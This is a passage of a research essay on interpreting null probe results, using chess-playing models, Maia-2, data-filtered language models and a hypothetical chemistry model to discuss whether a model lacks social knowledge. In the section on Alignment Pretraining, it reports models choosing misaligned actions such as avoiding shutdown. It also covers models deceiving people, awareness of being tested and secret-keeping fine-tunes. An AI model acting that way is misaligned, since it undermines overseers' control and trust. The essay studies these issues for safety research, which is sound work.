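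Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's exact rating. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the games involved players rated between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor estimate could not be far wrong. Karvonen therefore switched to classifying White as rated below 1550 or above 2050, an easier task that left more room to improve on the untrained baseline. The probes used activations from turns 25 to 35, where a turn is one move by each player.

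| Model | Accuracy after training | Accuracy with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |

On a scale where the untrained network's score is 0 and a score of 100 per cent is 1, the recovered shares are 0.62 and 0.69. The highest achievable score must be below 100 per cent, because strong players sometimes play badly and one game is not enough to determine a player's rating. The models therefore probably recover a larger share of the available information than 0.62 and 0.69.

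The probe's accuracy may also come partly from Black's moves, which are evidence about White's rating because chess websites mostly pair players of similar strength. A model that tracked only the general quality of play could score well on this test without distinguishing the two players. Testing on games between players of very different strength would show whether the model distinguishes them.

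Steering experiments provide evidence that the models use their estimate of player skill. Karvonen subtracted the average activations in 2,000 games by weak players from those in 2,000 games by strong players. Adding this difference to the larger model's activations while it played the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess engine, raised its win rate (counting draws as half) only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent. The small gain is not surprising, since the average player in the training games was already stronger than the model. Subtracting the difference lowered the win rate to 11.9 per cent, although more than 98 per cent of the model's moves were still legal.

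### Early moves, single boards, engine games and random games

Karvonen left out the early part of each game because skill would be hard to predict there. This reasoning is sound for the first few characters, because the input contains no evidence about the players before anyone has moved, and no probe of any network could do better than guess. A null result there would not be a case of gating.

The first few turns do contain some evidence of skill. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) sorted Lichess games into seven bands by the average rating of the two players. For each band, they built a simple statistical model that predicts a move from the previous four moves, without using the board position or the rules. They assigned each new game to the band whose model gave its moves the highest probability. From the first eight turns, this method identified the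 right band 31.7 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent for guessing.

With the first 50 turns, accuracy fell to 26.8 per cent. The longer record includes the first eight turns, so it contains at least as much information about skill. The fall must come from the method, which cannot distinguish good moves from bad ones once the players leave familiar openings. A low score in the middle of a game can therefore result from a weak method as well as from a lack of evidence.

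Omori and Tadepalli (2024), in *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, give a better idea of how much a whole game reveals about a player's skill. They trained a network to estimate ratings. Its average error was 239 points from the moves alone, compared with 346 for always guessing the average rating. Adding the time left on each player's clock reduced the error to 182. Karvonen's models aren't given clock times, so they can't detect differences in skill that show only in how players use their time.

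Even when the network is given clock times, its estimate from one game can be far off. In a fast game between players rated 2922 and 3163, it estimated both ratings at about 1460, close to the average rating in its training data. Omori and Tadepalli attribute this error to the small number of such strong players in the data.

A board position alone should contain less evidence of the players' skill than the whole game. An even position after 30 turns could come from two experts or from two beginners whose mistakes cancelled out. But a board still holds traces of earlier choices. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) demonstrated this in Othello, a simpler game. Its artificial players favoured one of the four corners, choosing the move nearest to it 80 per cent of the time and a random legal move otherwise. A probe identified the favoured corner with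 99 per cent accuracy in a model trained on these games, and with 93 per cent accuracy in a model trained only on random games, where no player had a favourite corner. The second model tracked the board, and in the games being probed the discs had piled up in the favoured corner.

*A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (Karvonen, 2024), an earlier account of the chess experiments, also describes a model trained on games in which Stockfish always played White at a rating of about 3200, while Black's rating ranged from 1300 to 3200. The entry for this model's skill probe is "N/A", which should not be read as a null result. White's strength never varied, so a probe for White's skill had no differences to detect. Black's strength did vary, and estimating it should help a model predict Black's moves. A probe for Black's skill might well succeed, but Karvonen reports no such test.

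Random games contain no evidence of a player's skill, because no player chose the moves, but a model may still produce an estimate. Karvonen started 4,000 games with 20 random moves each, and the probe classified 99.4 per cent of them as the work of a weak player. If a test set contained only such games, the probe's output would hardly vary, and the model would seem to have no concept of skill. Baldwin's probe, by contrast, gave ambiguous answers on random Othello games, and those answers changed as the game went on. This makes sense because random play looks like weak chess but doesn't favour any corner in Othello.

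| Input | Evidence of skill in the input | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Turns 25 to 35 of human games | Substantial | Probes succeed |
| First eight turns of human games | Some | Move statistics beat guessing, but Karvonen did not probe these turns |
| One board, with no history or ratings | Probably some | None for skill in chess |
| Stockfish games with White always at full strength | None that varies for White, some for Black | No probe result |
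| Games that open with 20 random moves | None about a player | The probe almost always indicates low skill |

In most of these cases, a probe would fail because the input contains little or no evidence of skill, not because the network ignores it. In human games, a model could still estimate skill only when the estimate helps it predict the next move. For example, when a player has only one legal move, the next move is the same whatever the player's strength, so an estimate wouldn't help. The model might leave the evidence at earlier tokens and retrieve it later, as language models seem to do with a character's emotions. Comparing forced and free moves in the same games would test this.

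The training objective could also matter. Suppose a model reads complete human games but learns to give the best move rather than the move the human played. Its input contains evidence of skill, but the best move does not depend on who is playing, so estimating skill would not help the model in training. A probe might still detect something related, such as the number of mistakes made so far in the game. Neither idea has experimental support yet.

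### A person or a statistic of moves

A skill estimate might be knowledge about a person or only a summary of the moves so far. Karvonen acknowledges that the probe could be detecting a feature that only correlates with skill.

There is a good case for the second view. A rating summarises results, and engines have ratings as well as people. Regan and Biswas, in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, estimate a player's strength by using an engine to measure how much worse each move was than the best one available. They point out that the method works equally well for software that makes mistakes. A language model could do something similar by keeping a running average of errors, without representing anything like a player. The simple classifier of Zhong and colleagues finds some evidence of skill in move sequences alone, and a probe on an untrained network reaches about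 70 per cent accuracy. The random openings are perhaps the clearest example, since the probe indicates a weak player although there was no player.

The case for the first view is that the estimate helps predict future moves. A record of past errors can only do this if it reflects a lasting property of the player. Regan and Biswas borrow their approach from the theory of test-taking, which treats ability as a property of the person and infers it from their answers. Most people would likewise call an exam mark information about the student, even though it is calculated from answers. Karvonen's steering results suggest that the chess models use their estimate to predict moves, because changing it alters the quality of later moves.

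Moves can also reveal a player's identity, not only their skill. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise players by their style. Given 100 games by an unknown player, it picked the right person out of 2,844 candidates 98 per cent of the time. It still succeeded 86 per cent of the time when the researchers removed the first 15 or so moves, which players often repeat from memory. Differences in skill cannot explain this, because accuracy was 92.6 per cent in a test restricted to players rated around 1900.

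Early moves that reveal little about a player's skill can still be very useful for identifying the player, provided there are enough games to compare. A simple comparison of five moves per game identified 93 per cent of the players when it used their openings, but only 24 per cent when it used later moves. In an earlier study, *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), accuracy among 400 players fell from 98.3 per cent with every move of 100 games to 11 per cent with only the later moves of 10 games.

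McIlroy-Young and colleagues also raise the possibility that a network trained to tell players apart picks up characteristics like gender or nationality. They could not check because the public game records do not include this information. A model that predicts moves in one anonymous game at a time would gain less from learning individual style, and Karvonen did not probe for it.

On balance, a skill estimate is knowledge about whoever chose the moves, and in a human game that is a person. This social knowledge is very limited, because the model need not represent what the player believes or wants, or distinguish people from engines. To test whether the estimate is more than a running average of errors, a researcher could compare the probe with a baseline that uses only how much White's moves worsened the position on average, as measured by an engine. If the probe did better, the model would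 be using other evidence, such as which kinds of mistake the player makes; otherwise, the running average would be a sufficient description.

### Predicting a weak player's moves

The larger model's win rate against Stockfish fell from 69.6 to 16.7 per cent when games began with 20 random moves. Adding the skill direction raised it to 43.2 per cent, recovering about half of the loss. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen explains that a model trained to continue games will predict weak moves if the opening suggests weak players. Part of the drop therefore occurred because the context kept the model from using ability it had, rather than because it had only memorised common patterns.

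A later study examined this effect in much more detail in Maia-2, a model trained on 169 million Lichess games to predict what a human of a given strength would play. Tang, Jiao and colleagues explain in *Maia-2* (2024) that the only position the model receives is the current one, and that its input also includes both players' rating categories. A successful probe for a player's rating would therefore not show that Maia-2 can estimate skill, because the rating category is already in the input. The same is true of its successor, Maia-3, which *Chessformer* (2026) describes.

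Supplying the rating lets a researcher keep the board and the weights the same, change only the rating, and see what else changes. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, did this with 1.15 million positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder for the weakest players and the best move for the strongest. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

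Researchers wanted to know whether, at low ratings, Maia-2 fails to represent the relevant facts about the board or represents them but doesn't use them to choose moves. To find out, they trained linear probes for 172 facts that a program can check from the board alone. Most concern a single square, such as whether the piece there has more attackers than defenders. Others concern pins (a piece that cannot safely move because it shields the king) and forks (one piece attacking two others).

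The probes averaged about 96 per cent accuracy, and the standard deviation for a typical fact was only 0.57 percentage points across the 11 rating categories. The facts also stayed in nearly the same format, since probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93 per cent accurate when tested at the lowest.

The researchers then froze the whole network except its output layer, which turns the final activations into a choice of move and holds 8.2 per cent of the parameters. They retrained this layer to choose the best move, with a separate version for each of 71 facts with enough suitable positions. They also tried steering the model by amplifying sparse autoencoder features associated with the relevant fact. The table gives the share of test positions where the model chose the best move.

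| Rating given to Maia-2 | Original model | With steering | With retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200 to 1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400 to 1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600 to 1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800 to 1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining on activations from the highest rating alone still gave 80.0 per cent accuracy in the lowest band. The new layers therefore didn't need training on low-rated activations to work on them. Amplifying randomly chosen features raised accuracy in that band to only 16.3 per cent, so the effect of steering depends on which features the researchers amplify.

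The way the researchers chose positions may have helped the retrained layers. For example, for a threat to the piece on e4, they kept only positions where the best move deals with that threat. A layer trained on those positions could learn to favour moves by the piece on e4 without reading the threat from the activations. This would also explain why layers trained for one fact mostly did worse than the original model on positions chosen for another, which Jiao and colleagues interpret as evidence that each layer draws on specific knowledge. The selection can't be the whole explanation, because a threatened piece can usually move to several squares and the layer had to choose the exact best move. Training the same layers on activations from an untrained network would show how much the selection contributes.

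### Gated encoding and gated use

Knowledge of a word's length is an example of gated encoding, since a probe can read much more of it when the model is asked about it. The Maia-2 experiment shows gated use, because the facts about the board remain readable at every rating but the rating changes whether they affect the move. The rating is information about a person, while the knowledge it gates is ordinary chess knowledge.

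The earlier toy model can show the difference. There the activations were *u + g·z·v*, so the fact *z* disappeared whenever the gate *g* was closed. With gated use, the activations are

*h = u + z·v*

on every input, and the gate decides only whether *z* influences the output. Suppose that it does so on a share *p* of the inputs. A good probe is now right every time, while someone who sees only the outputs can infer *z* with an accuracy of at most ½ + *p*/2. If *p* is 0.1, the probe scores 1 and the observer 0.55. With gated encoding, the probe would have been limited to 0.55 as well.

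Judging a model by its moves can therefore miss knowledge that a probe detects. In the test positions, at ratings where the original model had not yet found the best move, its moves failed to address the relevant fact 93.7 per cent of the time. Someone who looked only at those moves would wrongly conclude that the model cannot detect a threatened piece.

The toy model leaves out the fact that the activations reaching Maia-2's output layer must differ between ratings. That layer is the same for every rating and does not receive the rating directly, so the moves could not otherwise differ. The probes show only that the 172 facts remain readable despite this difference. Jiao and colleagues therefore claim only that a new output layer is enough to recover better moves, not that the output layer is where Maia-2 adjusts its play.

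The network's design may also partly explain the stability. Maia-2 first processes the board without using the rating, then passes the result through two further blocks where the rating affects attention. Each block adds to the existing activations rather than replacing them, so facts extracted in the first stage can remain to the end at any rating. The knowledge is still just as available, but a network that received the rating at the start might behave differently.

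Tang and colleagues had earlier probed Maia-2 for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, and the probes did better when the model received a higher rating. For simpler facts, such as whether the player has two bishops or can capture the opponent's queen, the rating made little difference. An overall evaluation depends on how the game might continue, whereas the 172 facts can all be read from the current board. Maia-2 may thus combine both kinds of gating, with low ratings weakening its encoding of which side is better but leaving its encoding of threats intact.

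## What a null result on in-domain inputs supports

A model trained only on chess games can estimate how strong the players are, so a narrow subject doesn't guarantee that a model holds no information about people. Some AI safety researchers would like that guarantee. "Thoughts on Human Models" (Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) discusses the benefits of avoiding models of humans. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a related proposal, STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internals, to make sure that it isn't modelling anything else.

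A system without detailed models of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people, which is its main advantage. Hubinger also suggests that modelling agents such as humans makes a system more likely to become an agent itself. But a system without these models couldn't help researchers align other AI systems with human wishes, because that work requires thinking about humans. Its discoveries might therefore make advanced AI easier to build without making it safer. Human supervision also makes it less certain that a system lacks these models, because people who correct its answers give it information about themselves.

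The plan works only if developers can check that the knowledge is missing. An obvious check is to run the system on science problems and confirm that probes find no social knowledge.

### Two conclusions from one null result

Someone might conclude from a null result on in-domain inputs that the model lacks the social knowledge, or only that this knowledge won't affect its behavior in deployment. These conclusions require different assumptions.

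| Premise | Needed for "the model lacks it" | Needed for "it will not act in deployment" |
|---|---|---|
| The probe detects the knowledge whenever the model computes it | Yes | Yes |
| The test inputs would evoke the knowledge if the weights held it | Yes | No |
| The test inputs are typical of deployment | No | Yes |
| Knowledge that the model does not compute on an input cannot affect its output there | No | Yes |

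Suppose the developers of a model that predicts the results of chemical reactions want to know whether it can tell when a chemist is mistaken about an experiment. They have 5,000 reaction equations, such as "CH₄ + 2 O₂ → CO₂ + 2 H₂O", but they can't train a probe on them because the equations include no one's beliefs to use as labels. So they train the probe on accounts of experiments in which some chemists are mistaken. When they apply it to the equations, its scores barely vary.

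This result gives almost no support to the claim that the model lacks the knowledge. Methane burns the same way whatever anyone believes, so the model never needs to consider beliefs to predict the products. The result better supports the conclusion that the knowledge probably stays inactive in deployment, because the tests are typical of deployment as long as users send only equations.

A year later, the company connects the model to its laboratory notebooks. In one entry, a chemist called Priya writes, "Yield 41 per cent again, though the catalyst is dry." A colleague, Tom, comments, "The bottle was open all weekend. I haven't told her yet." The company asks the model to predict the yield of Priya's next attempt, which depends partly on whether she finds out about the bottle. The tests on equations contained nothing like this, so they no longer support the second conclusion either.

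The company could make this change only with a model that reads English, because a model trained purely on equations couldn't interpret Priya's note. A model that can use the note has learned from text written by people, which is full of references to beliefs and intentions. The developers should therefore expect some social knowledge in any model they could usefully connect to a notebook, whatever the probe found on equations.

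The premise that uncomputed knowledge can't affect a model's output is nearly true by design, since the output depends on the model's activations. But training can give a model habits that suit people in general. If graders preferred confident answers, the model may write confidently for everyone without representing a particular reader's beliefs. A probe for those beliefs would then find nothing, even though the answers could still mislead people.

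### Models that never learned from the relevant text

Controlling the training data gives better evidence that a model lacks some knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter, which used a list of key terms, removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject when they had to score each possible answer separately. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not suffer.

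Ordinary multiple-choice questions were a less reliable test because, as with a probe, a model can score well above chance without the knowledge being tested. Always picking the longest of the four answers gave 46 per cent accuracy on the original set, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

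The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge. When developers suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, a few hundred steps of further training usually bring it back. The filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found a similar contrast for medicine. In its largest models (1.8 billion parameters), teaching medicine to a model whose training text had medical words blanked out took 13 times as many tokens as undoing later suppression. Slow relearning suggests, without relying on a probe, that the knowledge was missing rather than hidden.

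However, relearning speed also depends on how easy the network is to teach. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the training data of models with 1 billion parameters, and also trained some of them to predict medical text worse. To predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model, the models with this extra suppression needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as those with filtering alone. Filtering alone had already kept the models from learning medicine in the usual way, so the extra delay doesn't necessarily mean that the models with extra suppression knew less medicine.

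Later training can also give a model knowledge it lacked. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* covers a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers had withheld data on viruses.

In this 2026 study, the rank correlation between predictions and laboratory results on viral proteins was 0.116 lower for the filtered model than for an unfiltered one. Training the filtered model on the withheld data left no measurable gap. A finding that a model lacks some knowledge therefore applies only to the set of weights that was tested.

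A model that lacks the knowledge can still use it in deployment if the input supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Tom likewise supplies the knowledge to the chemistry model in his comment, where he says outright that Priya doesn't know about the bottle. Neither conclusion therefore implies the other, because a model can also have knowledge that its work never evokes.

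Social knowledge is also harder to filter out than facts about pathogens. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents than for general tendencies such as toxicity. Some social knowledge is precise, such as the fact that a particular chemist is careless. But almost any story implies the rule that people usually don't know about events they haven't witnessed, and removing every example would leave little ordinary text.

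In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, keeping basic facts about the subject. This filtered out one kind of knowledge that the model could apply to itself. They then told the model that it was an AI assistant and offered it two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The filtered model chose the misaligned action 31 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for an unfiltered one. Filtering changed the model's expectations of how an AI assistant behaves but did not eliminate them, and those that remained were perhaps drawn partly from text about people. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the unfiltered data lowered the rate to 9 per cent.

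### Prompts from outside the domain

The developers of the chemistry model could test it on stories about people, even though nobody plans to use it that way. The argument for doing so is that plans change, as they did with the notebooks, and that models pick up abilities nobody meant to teach them. Rathi and Radford cite the early language model GPT-2, which learned from English documents containing occasional bits of French. With suitable prompts, researchers could still get basic French out of it, an ability that a test in English would have missed.

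The objection to such a test is that it may teach the model the knowledge it is meant to detect. A prompt with five worked examples of mistaken characters gives the model a pattern to copy. Further training on stories is even riskier, because it changes the weights. Even when the model learns nothing new, the probe may learn the distinction from its own training examples.

Rathi and Radford's medical models show that a probe can succeed on a model that lacks the knowledge the probe seems to detect. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, but linear probes could distinguish medical words from other words almost as well in these models as in unfiltered ones. The filtered models could also learn to refuse medical questions, and those trained on text with medical words blanked out refused new ones about twice as often as the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford suggest that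 the filtered models separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, which requires no medical knowledge. Probes did worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one when they had to distinguish text on neurology from text on infectious disease, both of which were unfamiliar to the filtered models.

A probe that separates stories from equations in the chemistry model would have the same weakness. The developers should compare stories with one another, for example those where Alice is mistaken and those where she isn't. They should also repeat the test on an untrained network of the same design.

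With those controls, the case for out-of-domain tests is stronger when the claim is that a model lacks social knowledge, because in-domain inputs cannot test that claim if they never require the knowledge. To test the narrower claim that the knowledge stays inactive on equations, the developers need a good sample of equations rather than stories.

### How many contexts to test

Sampling can limit how often deployment evokes the knowledge. Suppose that a share *p* of contexts evokes it. The probability that *n* independent random contexts include none of these is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

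*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is

*p ≈ 3/n*

If a researcher tests 300 contexts and detects nothing, the knowledge could still be active in up to 1 per cent of such contexts. For a service that handles 10 million queries, that is up to 100,000. Lowering the limit to 10 queries would require testing 3 million contexts and detecting nothing.

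The calculation assumes that the contexts are independent random draws from deployment and that the probe detects every case where the model computes the knowledge. The bound rises when either assumption fails.

| What the researcher tested | Upper bound on the evoking share |
|---|---|
| 300 independent contexts with a perfect probe | 1% |
| 300 independent contexts with a probe that detects half of the cases | 2% |
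| Ten contexts from each of 30 chemists, where each chemist's contexts all evoke the knowledge or none do | 9.5% |
| 300 equations, after which notebook entries come to make up a fifth of all queries | 21% |

The last figure allows for the possibility that every notebook entry evokes the knowledge, because no entry in the sample could rule this out.

A probe for whether a chemist is mistaken returns yes or no on every input, even if the model has computed nothing about it, so the researcher has to look for unusually extreme scores. Suppose scores centre on 0 when the knowledge is inactive and on +4 or −4 when it is active, with a standard deviation of 1 around each centre. A cut-off of 3 in either direction catches 84 per cent of the active cases, so the bound for 300 contexts rises from 1 to 1.2 per cent. The cut-off also produces 0.8 false alarms on average. The researcher has to investigate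 each alarm, because ignoring them would guarantee a null result.

### Many wordings instead of many items

The wording of a test can matter more than the number of items. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies probes for a model's awareness of being tested. Researchers often build such a probe by averaging a model's activations on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average on prompts that describe ordinary use. They then score the model by how well the resulting direction separates other test questions from real requests.

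Noël paired each of six test announcements with each of six descriptions of ordinary use, and put the same tasks in all 36 pairs. In four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 when only the wording changed. A researcher could have concluded that larger models are either more aware of tests or less aware, depending on the prompt.

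He then calculated how reliably the scores distinguish the models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

*reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/kn)*

*M* is the variance due to lasting differences between models. *W* measures how much the differences between models change with the wording, *I* measures how much they change with the test items, and *R* is the remaining variance. The study uses *k* wordings and *n* blocks of items.

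With one wording and one sample of items, the reliability was 0.018, below a common standard of 0.80. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because *W* would still be divided by 1, the number of wordings. Unlimited wordings, with the study's own items, would raise it to 0.541.

These figures are rough because they come from four sizes of one model family. Noël repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. The reliability for a single wording was low across the three families but varied widely, from 0.012 to 0.263.

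The coefficient describes how well a test ranks models, so it doesn't give the probability of a false negative for any one model. The same practical problem arises, though, if all 300 notebook entries in a test end with the same question, because the researcher has sampled many entries but only one wording. The bound of 1 per cent then applies only to contexts with that question, not to deployment in general.

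Noël also found that a classifier that counts words separated the test questions from the real requests with an AUC of 0.993. Directions built from scrambled labels, which carry no information about testing, reached 70 to 116 per cent of the scores an earlier study had published for the four Qwen2.5 models. Varying the wording therefore doesn't replace a text baseline.

### Planting knowledge to check the method

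A null result means more if the same method succeeds on a model that is known to hold the knowledge. Researchers can create such a positive control by planting a fact in a model through further training. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) did this with a word-guessing game called Taboo. They trained 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, four for each of the secret words "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". Some copies learned to give hints without saying the word, and others learned to refuse when users tried to extract it.

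The researchers then asked unrelated questions, such as "What is 15 times 27?", and trained linear probes to identify the secret word from activations recorded during the answer. The unmodified model served as a sixth option, so guessing would be right 16.7 per cent of the time. The probes were right 98.3 to 99.7 per cent of the time, depending on the layer.

This could mean that a planted concept stays readable even when nothing in the conversation calls for it, but the probe may instead have learned to tell the copies apart, since answers from the same 20 copies appeared in both the training and the test data. Further training leaves small quirks in each copy, and a probe could learn that certain quirks go with "leaf" without detecting anything about leaves. Bersia and Gaintseva say that their result shows a lasting trace in each copy but doesn't show that the model uses the concept in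 off-topic answers. They also tried reading the word through the model's own output layer, which worked well when the copies gave hints but less well on off-topic questions, where some results were close to those for shuffled labels.

Training the probe on three of the copies for each word and testing it on the fourth would remove much of the doubt. The researchers report that probes transfer between differently trained copies, but they left the off-topic questions out of that test.

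The same experiments exposed a fault in another reading tool, the activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about a second model's activations. Oracles were worse at finding a secret word if they had been trained on a copy with that same word. For copies that gave hints and had trained only on the game, an oracle trained on the unmodified model named the secret word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on copies with a different secret word and 35 per cent for those trained on copies with the same word. Linear probes could still read the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. Developers who train an oracle on their own chemistry model may therefore teach it to overlook whatever is always present in that model.

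A positive control for the chemistry model could use notebooks in which either Priya or Tom habitually overestimates yields. The developers would train several copies on each version and check whether their method can tell which chemist's estimates a new copy has learned to discount. If the method works on notebook entries but fails on equations, a null result on equations doesn't show that the original model lacks such knowledge.

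Success on planted knowledge is still a best case, because intensive training on one fact probably leaves a stronger trace than scattered remarks in a large dataset. A more natural control is a pair of models, one trained with the relevant text and one without it. O'Brien and colleagues have released such pairs for biology, and the unfiltered model in each pair acquired its knowledge through ordinary training.

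### A testing procedure

A test also has to cover enough positions in the text. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, wrote stories of 32 sentences in which a concept such as ambition appears in only two. They trained their probes on pairs of short texts with matching structure, one with the concept and one without. In an example from Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe's output rose as the words began to imply ambition and fell when the story moved on. A probe applied only at the end of the story could have missed this rise.

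The developers of the chemistry model could combine these precautions as follows:

1. Decide whether the claim is that the model lacks the knowledge or that the knowledge stays inactive, and list the uses that the second claim covers.
2. Draw one set of contexts at random from those uses. Write another set that requires the knowledge, and put the same content into about ten different wordings. Noël's more favourable estimates of the number needed to compare models were nine and ten.
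3. Estimate the ceiling with human readers and the floor with text-only classifiers.
4. Train probes on contexts that evoke the knowledge, and test them on wordings they have not seen. Apply them at every token and at several layers, including any reasoning that the model writes before it answers.
5. Run the same tests on copies with planted knowledge and on a network with random weights. Use the detection rate from the planted copies to correct the sampling bound.
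6. Report the scores for each wording and position as well as the average.

The comparison with the planted copies determines how much a null result is worth.

| Chemistry model | Planted copies | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on equations | Nothing on equations | No conclusion, since the method may not work on equations |
| Nothing on equations | Detected on equations | The knowledge is probably inactive on equations |
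| Nothing on equations, detected on notebook entries | Detected on notebook entries | The model can compute the knowledge, and notebook entries evoke it |
| Nothing on either | Detected on notebook entries | Some evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, and better evidence that entries like those tested do not evoke it |

If the model is connected to a new source of text, a new random sample is needed, because the old one contained nothing from that source. The tests on contexts that require the knowledge need to be repeated after any further training, since the model may have learned it then.
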